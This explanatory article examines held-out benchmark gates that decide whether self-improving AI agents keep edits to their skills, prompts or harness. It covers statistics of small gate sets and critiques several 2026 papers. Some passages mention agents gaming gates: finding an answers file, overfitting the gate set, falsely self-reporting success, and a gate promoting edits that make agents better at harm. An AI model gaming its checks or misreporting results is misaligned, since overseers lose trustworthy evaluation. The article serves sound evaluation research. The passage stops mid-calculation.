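# Held-out benchmarks as gates on what AI systems learn: how they work, how they are gamed, and how to make them test generalisation

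## What does it mean to gate a learned behaviour on a held-out benchmark?

A held-out benchmark is a set of tasks, with a scoring method, that a learning system is not allowed to learn from. Machine learning researchers have long used such benchmarks to check whether a trained model works on anything besides its training examples. By 2026, these benchmarks were also used to control how AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) change themselves. An agent proposes a change to its own instructions, memory or code, and a score on held-out tasks determines whether the change is kept. A *gate* is a rule that uses test results to decide whether to keep a *learned behaviour*, meaning any lasting change in how the system acts that came from experience or training.

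Suppose a spreadsheet agent keeps failing tasks in which it writes a formula into a cell, because the checking program reads the cell's stored value and finds no result. From these failures, the agent drafts a rule: calculate the answer and write the value into the cell, rather than relying on Excel to calculate it later. The agent then attempts 40 tasks it has never seen, once with the rule and once without. It solves 22 without the rule and 25 with it, so the rule is kept. If it had solved 22 or fewer with the rule, the rule would have been discarded.

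The counts are invented, but the system in *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) learned almost exactly this rule. It improves an agent's written instructions by this kind of trial.

### Propose, test, promote or reject

The loop has an *optimiser*, which proposes a new version of the system, called the *candidate*. The optimiser can be a language model reading logs of failed tasks, a training algorithm, or a team of engineers. The candidate competes with the *incumbent*, the version now in use, on a set of held-out tasks called the *gate set*. If the candidate wins, it becomes the new incumbent, a step called *promotion*. Later runs start from the promoted version and later proposals build on it, so they inherit any mistake that gets through.

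Designs differ in how they run the test. Yang and colleagues store the incumbent's score and compare each candidate's score with it. But an agent's performance usually varies between runs, so the stored score may have been lucky. *GRASP* (2026) therefore reruns the incumbent alongside every candidate, on a balanced mix of tasks the agent previously passed and tasks it previously failed. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) draws a fresh batch of tasks for each round and tests both versions on it. Afterwards, it uses a separate frozen set to choose which of the promoted versions to export.

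The smallest thing that commonly goes through such a loop is a *skill*, a reusable written procedure. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) defines it as text placed in the model's context at the start of every attempt at a task. Prompts, the standing instructions to a model, go through the same loop, and so can the *harness*, the code around the model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model proposes limited edits to its own harness, and only edits that satisfy a rule against regression are accepted. In *AskALCF* (2026), a support agent for users of a supercomputing centre, a change must improve the cases it was meant for and leave a set of control cases stable, and human reviewers still decide whether it goes live.

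Memory is a more mixed case because much of it is never tested on a benchmark. The agent in *EvoAgent* (2026) records what a user tells it directly. If it infers something about the user from a pattern across conversations, it shows the inference as a suggestion and waits for the user to approve it.

Changes to model weights are gated too. A training run saves snapshots, called checkpoints, and engineers commonly keep the one that scores best on held-out data, or stop training when that score begins to fall. The same logic applies at the largest scale, where the candidate is a whole new model and the incumbent is the one customers already use. Changes to weights are harder to repair than changes to a skill, because a person can read a skill and delete a bad line, but nobody can do that with a change spread over billions of weights.

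### Three piles of tasks

A well-designed loop divides its tasks into three sets. The optimiser learns from the *training set*, which it can inspect freely. Scores on the *gate set* determine which proposals are promoted. The *sealed set* is scored only for a final check, and influences neither proposals nor promotions. Yang and colleagues split their tasks 2:1:7 by default, so a pool of 400 would give 80 for training, 40 for the gate and 280 sealed. The gate set is also called the validation set, dev set, selection split or holdout, and some papers swap the terms "validation" and "test".

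The sealed third set is needed even though the gate set was already held out from training. The promoted version was chosen because it scored well on the gate set, which makes that score an unreliable measure of how good it is. The sealed set played no part in the choice, so a score on it doesn't have this problem.

Keeping test sets sealed takes discipline that the field has not always had. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, recalls that researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory called for locking them in a vault. Sealing can also fail less visibly. SkillOpt's loop never consults its test tasks, but the paper reports test scores for many alternative settings of the loop. On all three benchmarks used for these comparisons, the headline result equals the best test score found while varying the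 size and schedule of edits. For spreadsheets, that score is 80.7%, compared with 77.5% under the default settings. The match suggests that test scores influenced which settings were used for the headline result, and to that extent the test tasks acted as a gate.

### The simplest rule, and the gap it cannot see

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, write the plain gate as a formula. Let $D$ be the gate set and let $v(S, x)$ be 1 if version $S$ of the system solves task $x$ and 0 if it does not. The mean score is

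$$J_D(S) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} v(S, x)$$

and the gate accepts the candidate exactly when $J_D(\text{candidate}) > J_D(\text{incumbent})$. In the spreadsheet example that is 25/40 = 0.625 against 22/40 = 0.55. The inequality is strict, so a tie leaves the incumbent in place.

An average score doesn't show which tasks were solved. The candidate's 25 might be the same 22 tasks the incumbent solved plus three more, or it might be 19 of those 22 plus six new ones. In the second case, each of the three tasks the candidate now fails is a *regression*, but the plain rule treats both cases alike. The rule also doesn't check whether a gain of three tasks out of 40 is more than luck, which is a concern with small sets.

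A gate also does not check whether its score rewards anything good. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) shows this experimentally with a gate that, on malicious tasks, counts completing the harmful objective as success. An edit that made the agent better at causing harm could then be promoted through the normal procedure.

Nobody runs a gate because they care about those 40 tasks in particular. The tasks stand for a wider range, say all the spreadsheet jobs the agent might meet, and the difference between performance on the set and performance on that range is the *generalisation gap*. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook, define it through errors, as the expected loss on the whole population minus the average loss on the sample. In terms of scores it becomes

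$$\text{gap}(S) = J_D(S) - J(S)$$

where $J(S)$ is the mean score over the whole range. If the candidate's true rate is 0.58, its gap is 0.045, and more than half of its apparent lead over 0.55 was never there (supposing that the incumbent's own score was accurate).

If a version is fixed before the tasks are drawn, luck neither raises nor lowers its score on average. If the version is chosen because it scored well, its score tends to be too high, since lucky versions are chosen more often than unlucky ones. For this reason, *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* requires a learned skill's gain on the gate set to exceed what selection alone would produce, and its gain on separate test tasks to exceed the spread in the original skill's scores across repeated runs.

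### Held out from what?

The generalisation gap concerns more tasks of the same kind. A random split of one pool of tasks gives no evidence that a behaviour will carry over to tasks of other kinds, though people often take "held up on held-out tasks" to mean that it will. Hardt and Recht write that generalisation in the textbook sense is "about doing well on more data from the same source", not about data from other sources.

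The spreadsheet rule can help on new tasks from the same source and still fail a user. All the gate tasks share a checking program that reads values out of cells, so writing finished values should help on the next thousand tasks from that source as well. But if an accountant asks for a column of formulas, so that the totals will change when next month's figures arrive, an agent that follows the rule would hand over fixed values that don't update. Yang and colleagues explain the rule as one for cases where the grader reads cell values, even if the request mentions formulas, but the one-sentence version they quote from the finished skill leaves out that condition. A larger gate set drawn from the same pool would not expose the problem and would only raise confidence in the rule.

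A test for carry-over deliberately changes something, and what it shows depends on what changed. Yang and colleagues moved a spreadsheet skill from one harness, OpenAI's Codex, to another, Anthropic's Claude Code, where it raised the score from 22.1% to 81.8%, slightly above the 80.4% achieved with a skill trained there directly. That is good evidence that the skill is not a list of Codex commands. It doesn't show that the skill would help the accountant, because the benchmark was the same in both harnesses. When they moved a skill learned on one mathematics benchmark to a different one, the gain was much smaller, at 3.7 points for the strongest model they tried.

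Researchers must judge how different a task has to be to count as another kind, and the more careful papers make that judgement explicit. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tested its robot agents on families of tasks absent from training. Some of these closely resembled training families, so the paper also gives a separate count for the six families that combine the robot's basic actions in new ways.

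Same-kind testing can still be useful in practice. The blog post *train test split* (2025) argues that benchmarks can predict performance on new data. It finds the results an excellent guide when a team builds its test set to mirror the real setting closely and keeps replacing old test data with new, as long as conditions shift only modestly. That seems right, but it depends on how closely the test set matches the real setting, and a team may have nothing to match if its agent will meet requests nobody has sampled yet.

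### When the gate set becomes a target

A gate set is supposed to test candidates without shaping them. An *optimisation target* is a score that the optimiser uses to generate or train candidates. The same 40 tasks can serve as either, depending on what information the optimiser receives after each test.

An accept-or-reject verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Hardt and Recht note in their analysis of reused test sets that a mean score over $n$ pass-or-fail tasks has $n+1$ possible values. For 40 tasks, that is at most about 5.4 bits.

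| What the optimiser gets back after a test on 40 tasks | Most it can learn from one test |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1 bit |
| The mean score | about 5.4 bits |
| Pass or fail on each task | 40 bits |
| The tasks themselves, with records of the failures | no fixed limit |

With verdicts alone, an optimiser can do little except keep proposing changes and see which ones pass, though over many rounds even this reveals information about the set. With the information in the last row, it can write a fix for each failed task by name, which makes the set partly a training set even if it is still labelled held-out. An engineer who reads the gate set's failures to decide what to fix is also training on it.

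Real systems differ in how much the gate reveals to the optimiser. SkillOpt's optimiser never sees the gate tasks, but it receives a list of its rejected edits and the drop in score each one caused, which is slightly more than a verdict. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives its proposer much more. Before each new attempt, the proposer reads a full record of every edit chosen for the harness, including the reason for the edit, the tasks the proposer predicted it would fix and what then happened to them. Those tasks are an optimisation target by design, so evidence of generalisation should come from the paper's held-out evaluation, which stays outside the loop.

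Training a model's weights with the gate score as the reward is the limiting case. Nothing remains held out.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The worry that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target is older than any of these systems. One of its two standard names, Goodhart's law, comes from a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had chosen certain measures of the money supply as targets because those measures had tracked the economy well. The relationships then broke down, worst of all for the measures chosen. Goodhart remarked that any regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse" under pressure from those who want to use it for control. He later said he meant this as a humorous throwaway line, in an account reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's Law* (2018). The best-known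 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached much the same conclusion. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, an earlier version of which he presented in May 1974, Campbell (1976) argued that the more a society relies on a numerical indicator for its decisions, the more the indicator invites corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. His example from schools fits gates better than any example from monetary policy. He thought achievement tests may be good indicators when teachers teach for general competence, but once the scores become the goal of teaching, they no longer indicate much and the teaching suffers too.

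The damage can vary enormously, and neither law predicts its size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its data, as one instance of Goodhart's law. It studies a simple model in which the measure equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the law is very weak. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score among the top-scoring options goes with a *lower* true value, and maximising the measure does harm. Luck on 40 pass-or-fail tasks looks more like the mild case, while a candidate that has found the file with the answers looks more like the severe one, because its score can be perfect whatever its ability.

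## What do gates add to systems that improve themselves?

The most direct way to measure what a gate adds is to run the same self-improving system with and without it. Few papers on self-improving agents report that comparison, and SkillOpt does not. It is still a good place to start, because it describes the whole loop in detail and later systems borrow its rule.

### One cycle of SkillOpt

In SkillOpt, a target model with fixed weights does the tasks, and a second model, the optimiser, edits the target's skill file. In each cycle, the target attempts a batch of 40 training tasks with the current skill in its context. The optimiser then reads the records of these attempts in groups of eight, with failures and successes in separate groups. It looks for mistakes that recur within a group and proposes additions, deletions and replacements to the skill file. It merges and ranks the proposals,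 then keeps at most four, a limit that falls to two as the run goes on. Yang and colleagues call this limit a textual learning rate because it restricts how much the skill can change in one step.

The target then attempts all the gate tasks with the edited skill, and the system promotes the edit only if the score is strictly higher. The system stores rejected edits, along with the drop in score for each, in a buffer that the optimiser reads in later cycles of the same epoch (one pass through the training tasks).

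At the end of each epoch from the second onward, the target attempts 20 training tasks twice, once with the skill from the end of the previous epoch and once with the current one. The optimiser uses the differences to write longer-term guidance into a part of the skill that ordinary edits can't change. In the paper's version, this guidance also has to pass the gate.

The gate sets vary widely in size. SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, has 400 training tasks, 200 gate tasks and 1,400 sealed tasks. ALFWorld, in which an agent does household chores in a text simulation, has 39, 140 and 134. LiveMathematicianBench, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, has 35 training items according to the paper, so the default 2:1:7 split would leave about 18 for the gate.

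At the default settings, a SearchQA run sends about 40 candidates to the gate, but only four updates made it into the final skill. Across the six benchmarks, final skills included between one and four updates, though each update can contain several changes to the text. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the average test score rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3% with one. The score on OfficeQA, which asks questions about office documents, rose from 33.1% to 72.1% with a single promoted update. SkillOpt had the best or joint-best score in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness the paper tested.

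These gains are for the whole system, and much of the improvement was available without any loop. A skill written by an expert scored 66.9% on OfficeQA and 72.9% on the spreadsheet benchmark where SkillOpt reached 80.7%. Wang and colleagues point out that the gate may have promoted some updates by luck.

The buffer makes the gate a source of training information as well as a filter. A mean score on 200 pass-or-fail tasks carries at most about 7.7 bits, so 40 such scores could give the optimiser at most about 300 bits about the gate set, and the real figure is surely far lower. The feedback does seem to help. Without the buffer, test scores fell by 1.6 points on SearchQA, 4.6 on spreadsheets and 2.4 on the mathematics questions (about three questions, if the default split applies). The optimiser also keeps a memory of which kinds of edit passed or failed, so some of this information remains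 available after the epoch ends.

### The missing comparison

Yang and colleagues write that held-out gating "prevents harmful proposals from accumulating". In their May 2026 paper, they test the system without several of its parts, including the limit on edits, the buffer and the end-of-epoch update, but they report no run without the gate. Users of the released code can't easily run that test themselves, because switching the gate off raises an error, according to Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide*.

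According to the same guide, however, the software now writes the end-of-epoch guidance into both the current skill and the best skill by default, whatever its effect on the gate score. A skill exported under the default settings will therefore contain some text that never had to pass the gate. Yang and colleagues explain in their code notes that they introduced this behaviour after submitting the paper, and that anyone reproducing the paper's results should turn gating back on. The guidance may matter a good deal, because removing it together with the optimiser's memory cut the spreadsheet score from 77.5% to 55.0%.

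*Agentic Skill Optimization over Lie Algebroids* (2026) reports the closest thing to a SkillOpt run without the gate, a check with eight training tasks and eight gate tasks. The gate blocked one edit that lowered the score. When every edit was accepted instead, the best score was 0.5, up from 0.375 at the start, a gain of one task out of eight. The paper presents the check as a diagnostic, and it is far too small to support any conclusion.

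The rival methods in Yang and colleagues' main results provide a better argument for testing edits. GPT-5.4 scored 50.0% on OfficeQA with no skill and 20.4% with a skill GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt from a task description. An expert-written skill lowered GPT-5.4-mini's ALFWorld score from 73.1% to 56.7%. Even a modest gate set would probably have detected losses this large. But selecting on validation tasks didn't always prevent such losses. With GEPA, which evolves prompts and chooses among them by validation score, one Qwen model scored 7.2% on the mathematics questions, compared with 31.2% with no skill.

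### Taking the gate away

In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) include a run of their system without its gate. Their agent, RSEA, carries a short text with three parts: a general strategy, a list of reusable skills and a playbook of procedures. In each generation, the agent attempts some training tasks, rewrites all three parts based on the results, and tests the new text on held-out tasks. The gate has two thresholds. A rewrite that at least matches the working version replaces it as the starting point for further rewrites, so the search can continue even when scores don't improve. Only a rewrite that strictly beats the best score so far becomes the version to export. If none does, RSEA exports an empty text and behaves exactly like the plain agent it started from.

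In Nguyen and colleagues' ungated run on ALFWorld, the system chose the version that scored best on the tasks it had learned from. That version solved 100% of those tasks but 66.7% of the test tasks. The abstract attributes the 33-point drop to removing held-out selection.

The 33 points, however, are the difference between two scores of the same ungated agent. The gate's contribution is the difference between the gated and ungated agents on the same test, where they scored 67.3% and 66.7%. The plain agent scored 63.6%. All three figures fit a test of 54 tasks with three attempts each, the setup of the paper's other ablation. If this experiment used the same setup, the gated agent succeeded on one more attempt out of 162. The experiment shows that a score on the training tasks is useless as an estimate of performance, but it gives almost no evidence that the gate produced a better agent.

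The gate was clearly useful on WebShop, a simulated online shop. RSEA's rewrites did badly there, but its gate rejected all of them, so RSEA exported the empty text and scored 0.44, close to the plain agent's 0.43. The paper also reports a score of 0.14 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, an existing method in which the agent keeps rewriting a sheet of notes as it works, with no held-out check.

It's less clear that the missing gate explains Dynamic Cheatsheet's collapse, because the two methods also differ in what they write and when. Going without a gate was evidently risky, but it sometimes worked well. Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures from successful runs and also has no gate, had the best score of any method on WebShop (0.46) and on τ-bench (51.7%), a test of customer-service agents. On ALFWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet itself scored slightly above RSEA, at 70.7% against 69.3%.

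### What "monotone-safe" covers

Nguyen and colleagues call RSEA "monotone-safe" and write in their introduction that a loop with such a gate "cannot do worse than not evolving at all". This is true only of the measured score on the gate set, which can't fall because the algorithm replaces the exported version only when that score rises. The algorithm doesn't guarantee the same for new tasks. Even on the gate tasks, the candidate's true success rate may be lower than the plain agent's if chance raised its measured score.

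How well the guarantee holds beyond the gate set depends on the set's size, which the paper doesn't state. For ALFWorld, it says only that 30 development tasks were split between training and gating, so the gate set had fewer than 30. For τ-bench, the best gate score rose from 0.20 to 0.36, and both scores are consistent with a gate set of 25 tasks.

The same τ-bench run shows the limit of the guarantee. The gate score nearly doubled, but on 60 new tasks the evolved agent solved 40.0% and the plain agent 41.7%, a difference of one task. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, RSEA was also one task behind, out of 30. Neither difference is evidence of harm. Nguyen and colleagues write that RSEA "never significantly underperforms", but on tests of 30 or 60 tasks a moderate loss could easily fail to reach significance. They concede that the guarantee holds on the validation tasks but not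 on every sample of test tasks when the validation set is small.

### A round that the gate rejected

*Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which results on the sealed set agreed with those on the gate. The agent writes scripts for chip-design software, which is poorly documented and often fails without a useful error message. After each round of training tasks, the agent condenses its records into a memory of short entries and skills. The researchers used 98 tasks for training, 20 for the gate and 40 for the final test, and evaluated each version five times.

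Their gate is looser than SkillOpt's. It keeps a round's changes unless the score on the gate set falls more than five points (one task out of 20) below the previous round's score.

| Version | Memory entries | Gate set, 20 tasks | Test set, 40 tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned memory | 0 | not reported | 66.0% ± 7.2 | |
| Round 1 | 256 | 81.0% ± 8.2 | 78.0% ± 9.9 | kept |
| Round 2 | 334 | 88.0% ± 2.7 | 80.0% ± 3.1 | kept |
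| Round 3 | 386 | 80.0% ± 3.5 | 75.5% ± 6.7 | rejected |

The gate rejected round 3, and the system went back to the memory from round 2. Round 3 also did worse on the test set (75.5% against 80.0%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the gate had caught real overfitting. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. With five runs per version, the standard error of that 4.5-point difference is about 3.3 points, and that leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of these 40 tasks. This was also the only rejection in the experiment, and a gate that accepted or rejected updates at random could have made the same decision.

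Most of the benefit came from learning rather than gating. The test score rose by 14 points over the first two rounds, 12 of them in round 1, and the gate then avoided a possible loss of 4.5 points. The rule compares each round only with the one before, so its tolerance would let through four successive drops of five points, leaving the agent 20 points worse off. Three rounds are too few to expose this weakness, which comparing each round with the best earlier one would fix.

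Liu and colleagues have firmer evidence about a different kind of check, which decides what may enter the memory as verified knowledge. They had the system draw lessons from the records of 24 failed tasks and rely on the agent's own report of whether it had succeeded. Twelve of the 24 produced at least one entry wrongly marked as verified. Using the external test's result instead of the agent's report prevented this. Part of a gate's value may come simply from not letting the agent judge its own success.

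### Skills that are harmless alone

When an agent accumulates many skills, two pieces of advice can each be harmless alone but conflict when the agent reads both, a problem that a single skill file mostly avoids. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, built a two-stage gate for this problem and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line tasks. They used 50 tasks to produce skills, 14 for the gate and 25 for a final test.

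In the first stage, a new skill must have the right format and pass a replay, in which the agent attempts the 14 gate tasks with and without the skill and must not do worse with it. A language model then reviews the skill's text for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The second stage builds the set of active skills by repeatedly adding the skill that most improves the joint score, averaged over three replays, until no remaining skill helps.

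The comparison system accepted every skill. Both started from a version with three hand-written skills, which solved 46% of the 50 tasks.

| Round | Skills, no gate | Solved, no gate | Skills, gated | Solved, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without the gate, the agent improved for three rounds and then lost most of its gains. Shang and colleagues also removed parts of the gate one at a time. Removing the replay on held-out tasks lowered the score by 10 points, from 72% to 62%. Removing the joint check lowered it by 8 points and let the active set grow from 37 skills to 58, all of which had passed individually. Removing the language model's review lowered the score by 4 points, and removing the format check lowered it by 2.

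This is the most informative of the removal experiments, because it separates the parts of a gate and ranks the behavioural test above the checks that only read the skill. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. All these scores come from the same 50 tasks that supplied the skills, so a ten-point difference is five tasks, and the 95% intervals are about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues base their argument on the shapes of the two curves, which they say chance could not produce with 50 tasks, but that claim is too strong when there is only one curve per method.

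Shang and colleagues report no ungated result on the 25 final test tasks, where the system solved 11 (44%) with the gated skills and 8 (32%) with the hand-written ones. Their only comparison of gated and ungated skills on new tasks uses a different benchmark of 200 short exercises in writing shell commands, where the gated skills scored 69.0% and the ungated ones 65.5%. The gated skills led by 22 points on the original tasks but by only 3.5 on these, and the ungated skills still beat the hand-written ones by 8 points. They suggest that short tasks draw on few skills, which leaves less room for conflicts. This is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the possibility that the original tasks exaggerated the gate's value.

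The paper also argues that gating has to happen before a skill enters use, because the damage can't be undone later. When an agent writes new skills with a bad one in its context, the new skills can inherit the mistake. Deleting the eight skills identified as culprits raised the ungated system's score only from 50% to 52%. Deleting their descendants too recovered 6.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the peak. But a team that had saved the whole collection at round 3 could have recovered the full loss by restoring it, as Liu and colleagues' system does when it rejects a round. The result is a good argument against cleaning up skill by skill, but it doesn't rule out a later check if somebody keeps old versions and tests them often enough to know which one to restore. The gated system still finished 10 points above the ungated system's best round.

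*MultiEvoSkill* (2026) also supports this, using a five-part gate in which some parts test the agent's behaviour and others check how the skill is organised. Removing any single part lowered scores by between 1.46 and 14.74 points. The largest drop was on the WikiHow benchmark, when the gate no longer required a majority of a jury to approve each change.

Gates of this kind improve only what they score. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* measured how 59 proposed edits changed the amount of text the agent had to process, which determines much of its running cost. The amount increased with 73% of the edits the gate kept and 76% of those it rejected, so selecting for task success did little to hold down cost.

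### The gate that AlphaZero dropped

One of the best-known gates in machine learning predates language-model agents, and its designers later removed it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. One network generated the games, and a training process used them to improve a newer copy. At regular checkpoints, the newer network played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it as the generator of games if it won more than 55% of them. Otherwise, the newer network continued training from where it was, so the gate controlled which network produced the training data but never undid any learning.

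This test was strict compared with those in the agent systems above. If two players are equally strong, a given one has about a 2% chance of winning more than 220 of 400 independent games. In simulations in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, a gate that required a single win on the development set accepted 24% to 41% of candidates that were no better than the incumbent. Requiring the candidate to win again on a second run reduced this to 6% to 17%. AlphaGo Zero's test also used newly played games each time, so a network could not pass by fitting a fixed list of questions.

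AlphaZero, the more general successor that DeepMind introduced later the same year, dropped the test. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to generate games. It won about 60% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero. Other things had also changed, including the computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the gate. But it shows that a self-improving system can reach a very high level without one.

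Two features of self-play help to explain why. First, the opponent gets stronger as the network does, and when the network picks up a bad habit, the next games can expose it and supply the data to correct it. An agent learning from 80 spreadsheet tasks gets no such supply of new problems to expose a bad rule. Second, the rules of Go score every game exactly.

The second is that the updates are small and continuous. A poor checkpoint in AlphaZero affected only the games played before the next one arrived, and training was already changing the weights. A gate there would have prevented little harm and delayed the use of better networks. A promoted skill edit, by contrast, can change behaviour on every later task, and it stays in place until a later edit happens to replace it.

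Self-play is not a complete safeguard either, because a player can learn to beat its latest opponent while becoming weaker against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaGo Zero's gate would have missed this too, since it tested only against the current best network. As a rough guide, an agent might not need a gate if it has a constant supply of fresh, reliably scored tasks and later training can easily reverse its updates. The skill-learning systems described here have a few dozen or a few hundred fixed tasks and make a handful of lasting changes, so a single bad promotion can do much more damage.

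## How much can a small set of tasks show about one change?

The spreadsheet candidate's lead of three tasks out of 40 could be luck. To judge whether it is, we need to know how much scores vary when nothing real has changed. We can calculate this fairly exactly with standard statistics for a single decision, if the tasks had no part in shaping the candidate.

### The standard error of a pass rate

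Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of questions. Another draw would have produced another score. The *standard error* measures how far a score typically falls from the true pass rate. For $n$ independent pass-or-fail tasks and a true pass rate $p$, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows $p$, so in practice people put the observed rate in its place. For a system that truly solves 60% of tasks, the formula gives these values:

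| Tasks | Standard error | Range that holds about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 points | 39% to 81% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 56% to 64% |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

The ranges extend 1.96 standard errors either way, which assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using such error bars on sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. On a set of 20 tasks, a model that solves them all has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its ability were known perfectly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is more accurate near 0% and 100%. For 20 out of 20, the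 Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of about one in six.

All of this assumes that the tasks are independent. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, was three times as large once he accounted for questions sharing a passage. For the same reason, 40 spreadsheet tasks built from eight workbooks might provide only as much information as a much smaller set of independent tasks.

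### The best of fifty candidates

Suppose an optimiser produces 50 candidates, all of which truly solve 60% of tasks, and each is scored on its own 20 tasks. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one candidate solves at most $k$ tasks, then $F(k)^{50}$ is the probability that none of them solves more than $k$. The expected number of tasks solved by the best-looking candidate is therefore

$$\sum_{k=0}^{19} \left(1 - F(k)^{50}\right) \approx 16.7$$

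That is a score of about 83%, 23 points too high, although no individual test was biased. With 100 tasks each, the best score would be about 71%, and with 500, about 65%.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. With three equally good options, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The shortfall shrinks when the options really differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. An optimiser that makes small edits to one skill will mostly produce candidates of similar quality, and the effect is strongest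 when candidates are similar.

The winner's curse can lead to worse choices as well as inflated scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser, with the same proposed instructions but validation sets of two sizes. On TREC, a question-classification task, the prompts it chose with 16 validation items improved held-out accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 11.4 points for those it chose with the larger set. Scores on the smaller set overstated the gain by 5.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the larger one. Sixteen items can't separate many candidates. In these runs, between six and nine tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept whichever came first.

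Real gates usually give every candidate the same tasks, which weakens the curse. An easy draw of 20 tasks raises all 50 scores together, so it can't make one candidate look better than another. The remaining noise is mostly luck in individual attempts, such as whether the agent happened to try the right approach. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) uses a simple model in which a system's chance of solving each task follows a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, so many tasks are nearly certain successes or nearly certain failures. The model fits many benchmarks well and implies that half of the variance in a single score comes from which tasks were drawn and half from luck in the attempts. Under this model, if all 50 candidates have the same chance as each other on every task, the best one should score about 77% rather than 83%.

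The shared half of the error still distorts each score. In the TREC experiment, the starting prompt's validation score ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high, depending on which 16 items it was tested on. This is a good reason to score the incumbent on the same tasks as the candidate and use only the difference between their scores.

### Counting wins and losses

The difference between two average scores hides regressions, sometimes many. *SkillSpec* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised question-answering skill that raised the number of correct answers on 1,400 test questions from 999 to 1,005. The agent corrected 58 of its earlier wrong answers but got 52 questions wrong that it had previously got right.

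Comparing the two versions task by task reveals regressions. A task that only the candidate solves is a *win*, and each regression is a *loss*. With $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses on $n$ tasks, the difference in average score is $(w-\ell)/n$. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, don't help to show which version is better.

Now suppose the candidate is no better, so that any task on which the two versions differ is equally likely to be a win or a loss. The wins then behave like heads in $m = w + \ell$ tosses of a fair coin. The probability of getting at least $w$ heads is

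$$p = \Pr[\text{Bin}(m, \tfrac{1}{2}) \geq w] = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{k=w}^{m}\binom{m}{k}$$

Statisticians call this the one-sided sign test, or the exact McNemar test. Its p-value is the chance that an equally good candidate would do at least this well. It is not the chance that the candidate is useless, which also depends on how often the optimiser proposes useless edits.

With five wins and three losses, $p = (56+28+8+1)/256 = 0.36$, so a record at least this good would occur by luck more than a third of the time. With eight wins and no losses, $p = 1/256 = 0.004$. In general, $w$ wins and no losses give $p = 1/2^w$, which is 0.063 for four wins and 0.031 for five. A candidate therefore cannot pass the usual 5% threshold unless at least five outcomes change.

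The spreadsheet candidate fails this test in both versions described earlier. If it solved the incumbent's 22 tasks plus three more, $p = 0.125$. If it gained six tasks and lost three, $p = 0.25$. The 58 wins and 52 losses in SkillSpec give $p$ of about 0.32. SkillSpec also reports a revision to a document-reading skill that produced 14 wins and 13 losses, for which $p$ is exactly 0.5.

### How many tasks a five-point gain needs

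A gate designer can also calculate how many tasks it takes to detect an improvement of a given size. Suppose the candidate is truly five percentage points better and 20% of tasks change outcome, so 12.5% are wins and 7.5% are losses. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and everything else as 0, Sida Wang shows that the variance per task is the fraction of tasks that change outcome minus the square of the gain, or $0.20 - 0.05^2 = 0.1975$.

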